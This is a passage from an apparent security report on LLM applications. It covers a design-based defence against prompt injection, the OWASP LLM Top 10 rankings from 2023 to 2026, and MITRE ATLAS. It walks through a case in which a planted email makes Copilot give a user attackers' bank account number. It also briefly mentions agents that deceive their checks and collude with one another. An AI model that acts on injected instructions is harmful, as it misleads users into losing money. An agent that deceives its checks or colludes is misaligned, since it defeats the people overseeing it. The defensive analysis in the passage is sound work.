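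The most promising research tries to separate instructions from data using controls outside the model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues use two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a policy. The system would therefore not send a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email unless the policy allowed it.

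This is the closest equivalent yet to a parameterised query. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system, which seems an acceptable loss for a bank. But somebody has to write the policies, and the design cannot stop a hostile email from distorting the assistant's summary of that email. It also works poorly for requests such as "do what the message from my manager asks", where the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email.

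*Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." That is still roughly right for general-purpose products.

### The OWASP list and its editions

OWASP was already known for its list of the ten main web application risks. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the LLM list's founder, Steve Wilson, recalls collecting research on LLM security in spring 2023 and asking ChatGPT to draft a top ten in the same format. He sent the draft to one of OWASP's founders, and a large volunteer project followed. OWASP (2023) credits nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, who wrote up 43 threats and narrowed them to ten in several rounds of voting.

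Bugcrowd, a company that organises security testing, says the list was first released in August 2023 and has been revised twice since. The 2026 ranks below come from Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

| Risk (2026 name, where there is one) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
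| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It was eighth on OWASP's 2023 list, although Banach (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs (2025 update)*, lists it among the new categories of the 2025 edition. The two new entries in 2025 were leaks of system prompts, in which developers sometimes leave passwords, and weaknesses in the numerical indexes that applications use to search documents by meaning. OWASP also dropped model theft as a separate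 entry and moved copying a model through its answers into unbounded consumption, which also covers attackers who run up a company's computing bill.

The rise of excessive agency to third place in 2026 fits the spread of agents. The fall of improper output handling from second to tenth is more surprising. Improper output handling means passing a model's answer to another program unchecked, which may let an attacker's text run as code. Course notes on LLM security from LMU, a university in Los Angeles, treat the ease of running an attacker's code through an LLM as the biggest issue. The fall may be partly because the same failure in an agent can count as excessive agency.

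Volunteers rank the risks by judgement, so Lukatsky's complaint that coloured grids depend on who fills them in applies here too. A company whose chatbot has no tools should not rank excessive agency third just because OWASP does. The list works better as a set of questions to ask about every application. Bugcrowd points to a separate OWASP top ten for agents, released in December 2025.

### Using the list with ATLAS

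OWASP's entry on prompt injection helps developers decide what to build, while ATLAS helps security teams work out what an attacker would do next. ATLAS lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, with direct and indirect injection as sub-techniques. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but ATLAS lists it as a separate technique, AML.T0054, so a team that tests only for AML.T0051 would leave part of OWASP's first risk untested.

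An ATLAS case study shows how the two can be used together. In 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity emailed a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, it found the email and replied with the attackers' account number. The developer, using OWASP's list, might conclude that Copilot should not treat an unknown sender's email as a source of bank details, and should display the source of every account number. The security team, using ATLAS, would follow the steps in order, from planting the email to the false answer, and look for a way to detect or interrupt each one. A rule that employees confirm new bank details by telephone would stop the payment even if every technical defence failed.

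That last measure comes from following Lukatsky's recommendation to start with the event, in this case a large payment to the wrong account. OWASP and ATLAS start with the attack. A bank that worked only from the event might never think of an attack through an email that no employee opens. If it used only the catalogues, it could spend months on attacks that would lose it no money.

### Other Russian work

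The Positive Technologies and ITMO study covers more than either catalogue. According to Positive Technologies' announcement, about 50 authors spent several months on it, covering AI in security products, threats to AI systems and the effect of AI on the security of program code. The company says it treats these together because an agent investigating a cyberattack may itself become a target. This is a sound point, because such an agent has to read files and messages that the attacker wrote, and it often has wide access to the network. CNews reports the study's overall finding that defence lags behind attack. The tests of 2025 and 2026 support this finding.

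Other Russian commentators pay more attention to agents that cause trouble on their own. Пылёва (2026), in *Топ-5 киберугроз* ("Top five cyberthreats"), lists agents that deceive the checks on them and agents that collude, alongside cyberattacks and access to company data. Neither deception nor collusion requires an outside attacker, so filtering hostile emails would not stop them, but limiting the agents' access would reduce the damage. Kulashova, a vice-president of Kaspersky, told the newspaper *Vedomosti* in November 2026 that companies cannot yet fully trust agents and need to control what they do.

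Many companies would have to find the AI systems in use before they could protect them. A 2026 review by CNews describes Russian employees uploading confidential data to public AI services without approval, and agents on company networks that existing security tools do not detect. CNews considers the first Russian products for the problem to be mostly adaptations of old tools. This complicates Lukatsky's method, which relies on a survey of the company's systems. If the survey misses an assistant that an employee recently connected to the company's mail, the plan will protect the mail server but will not stop the assistant from forwarding whatever it can read.
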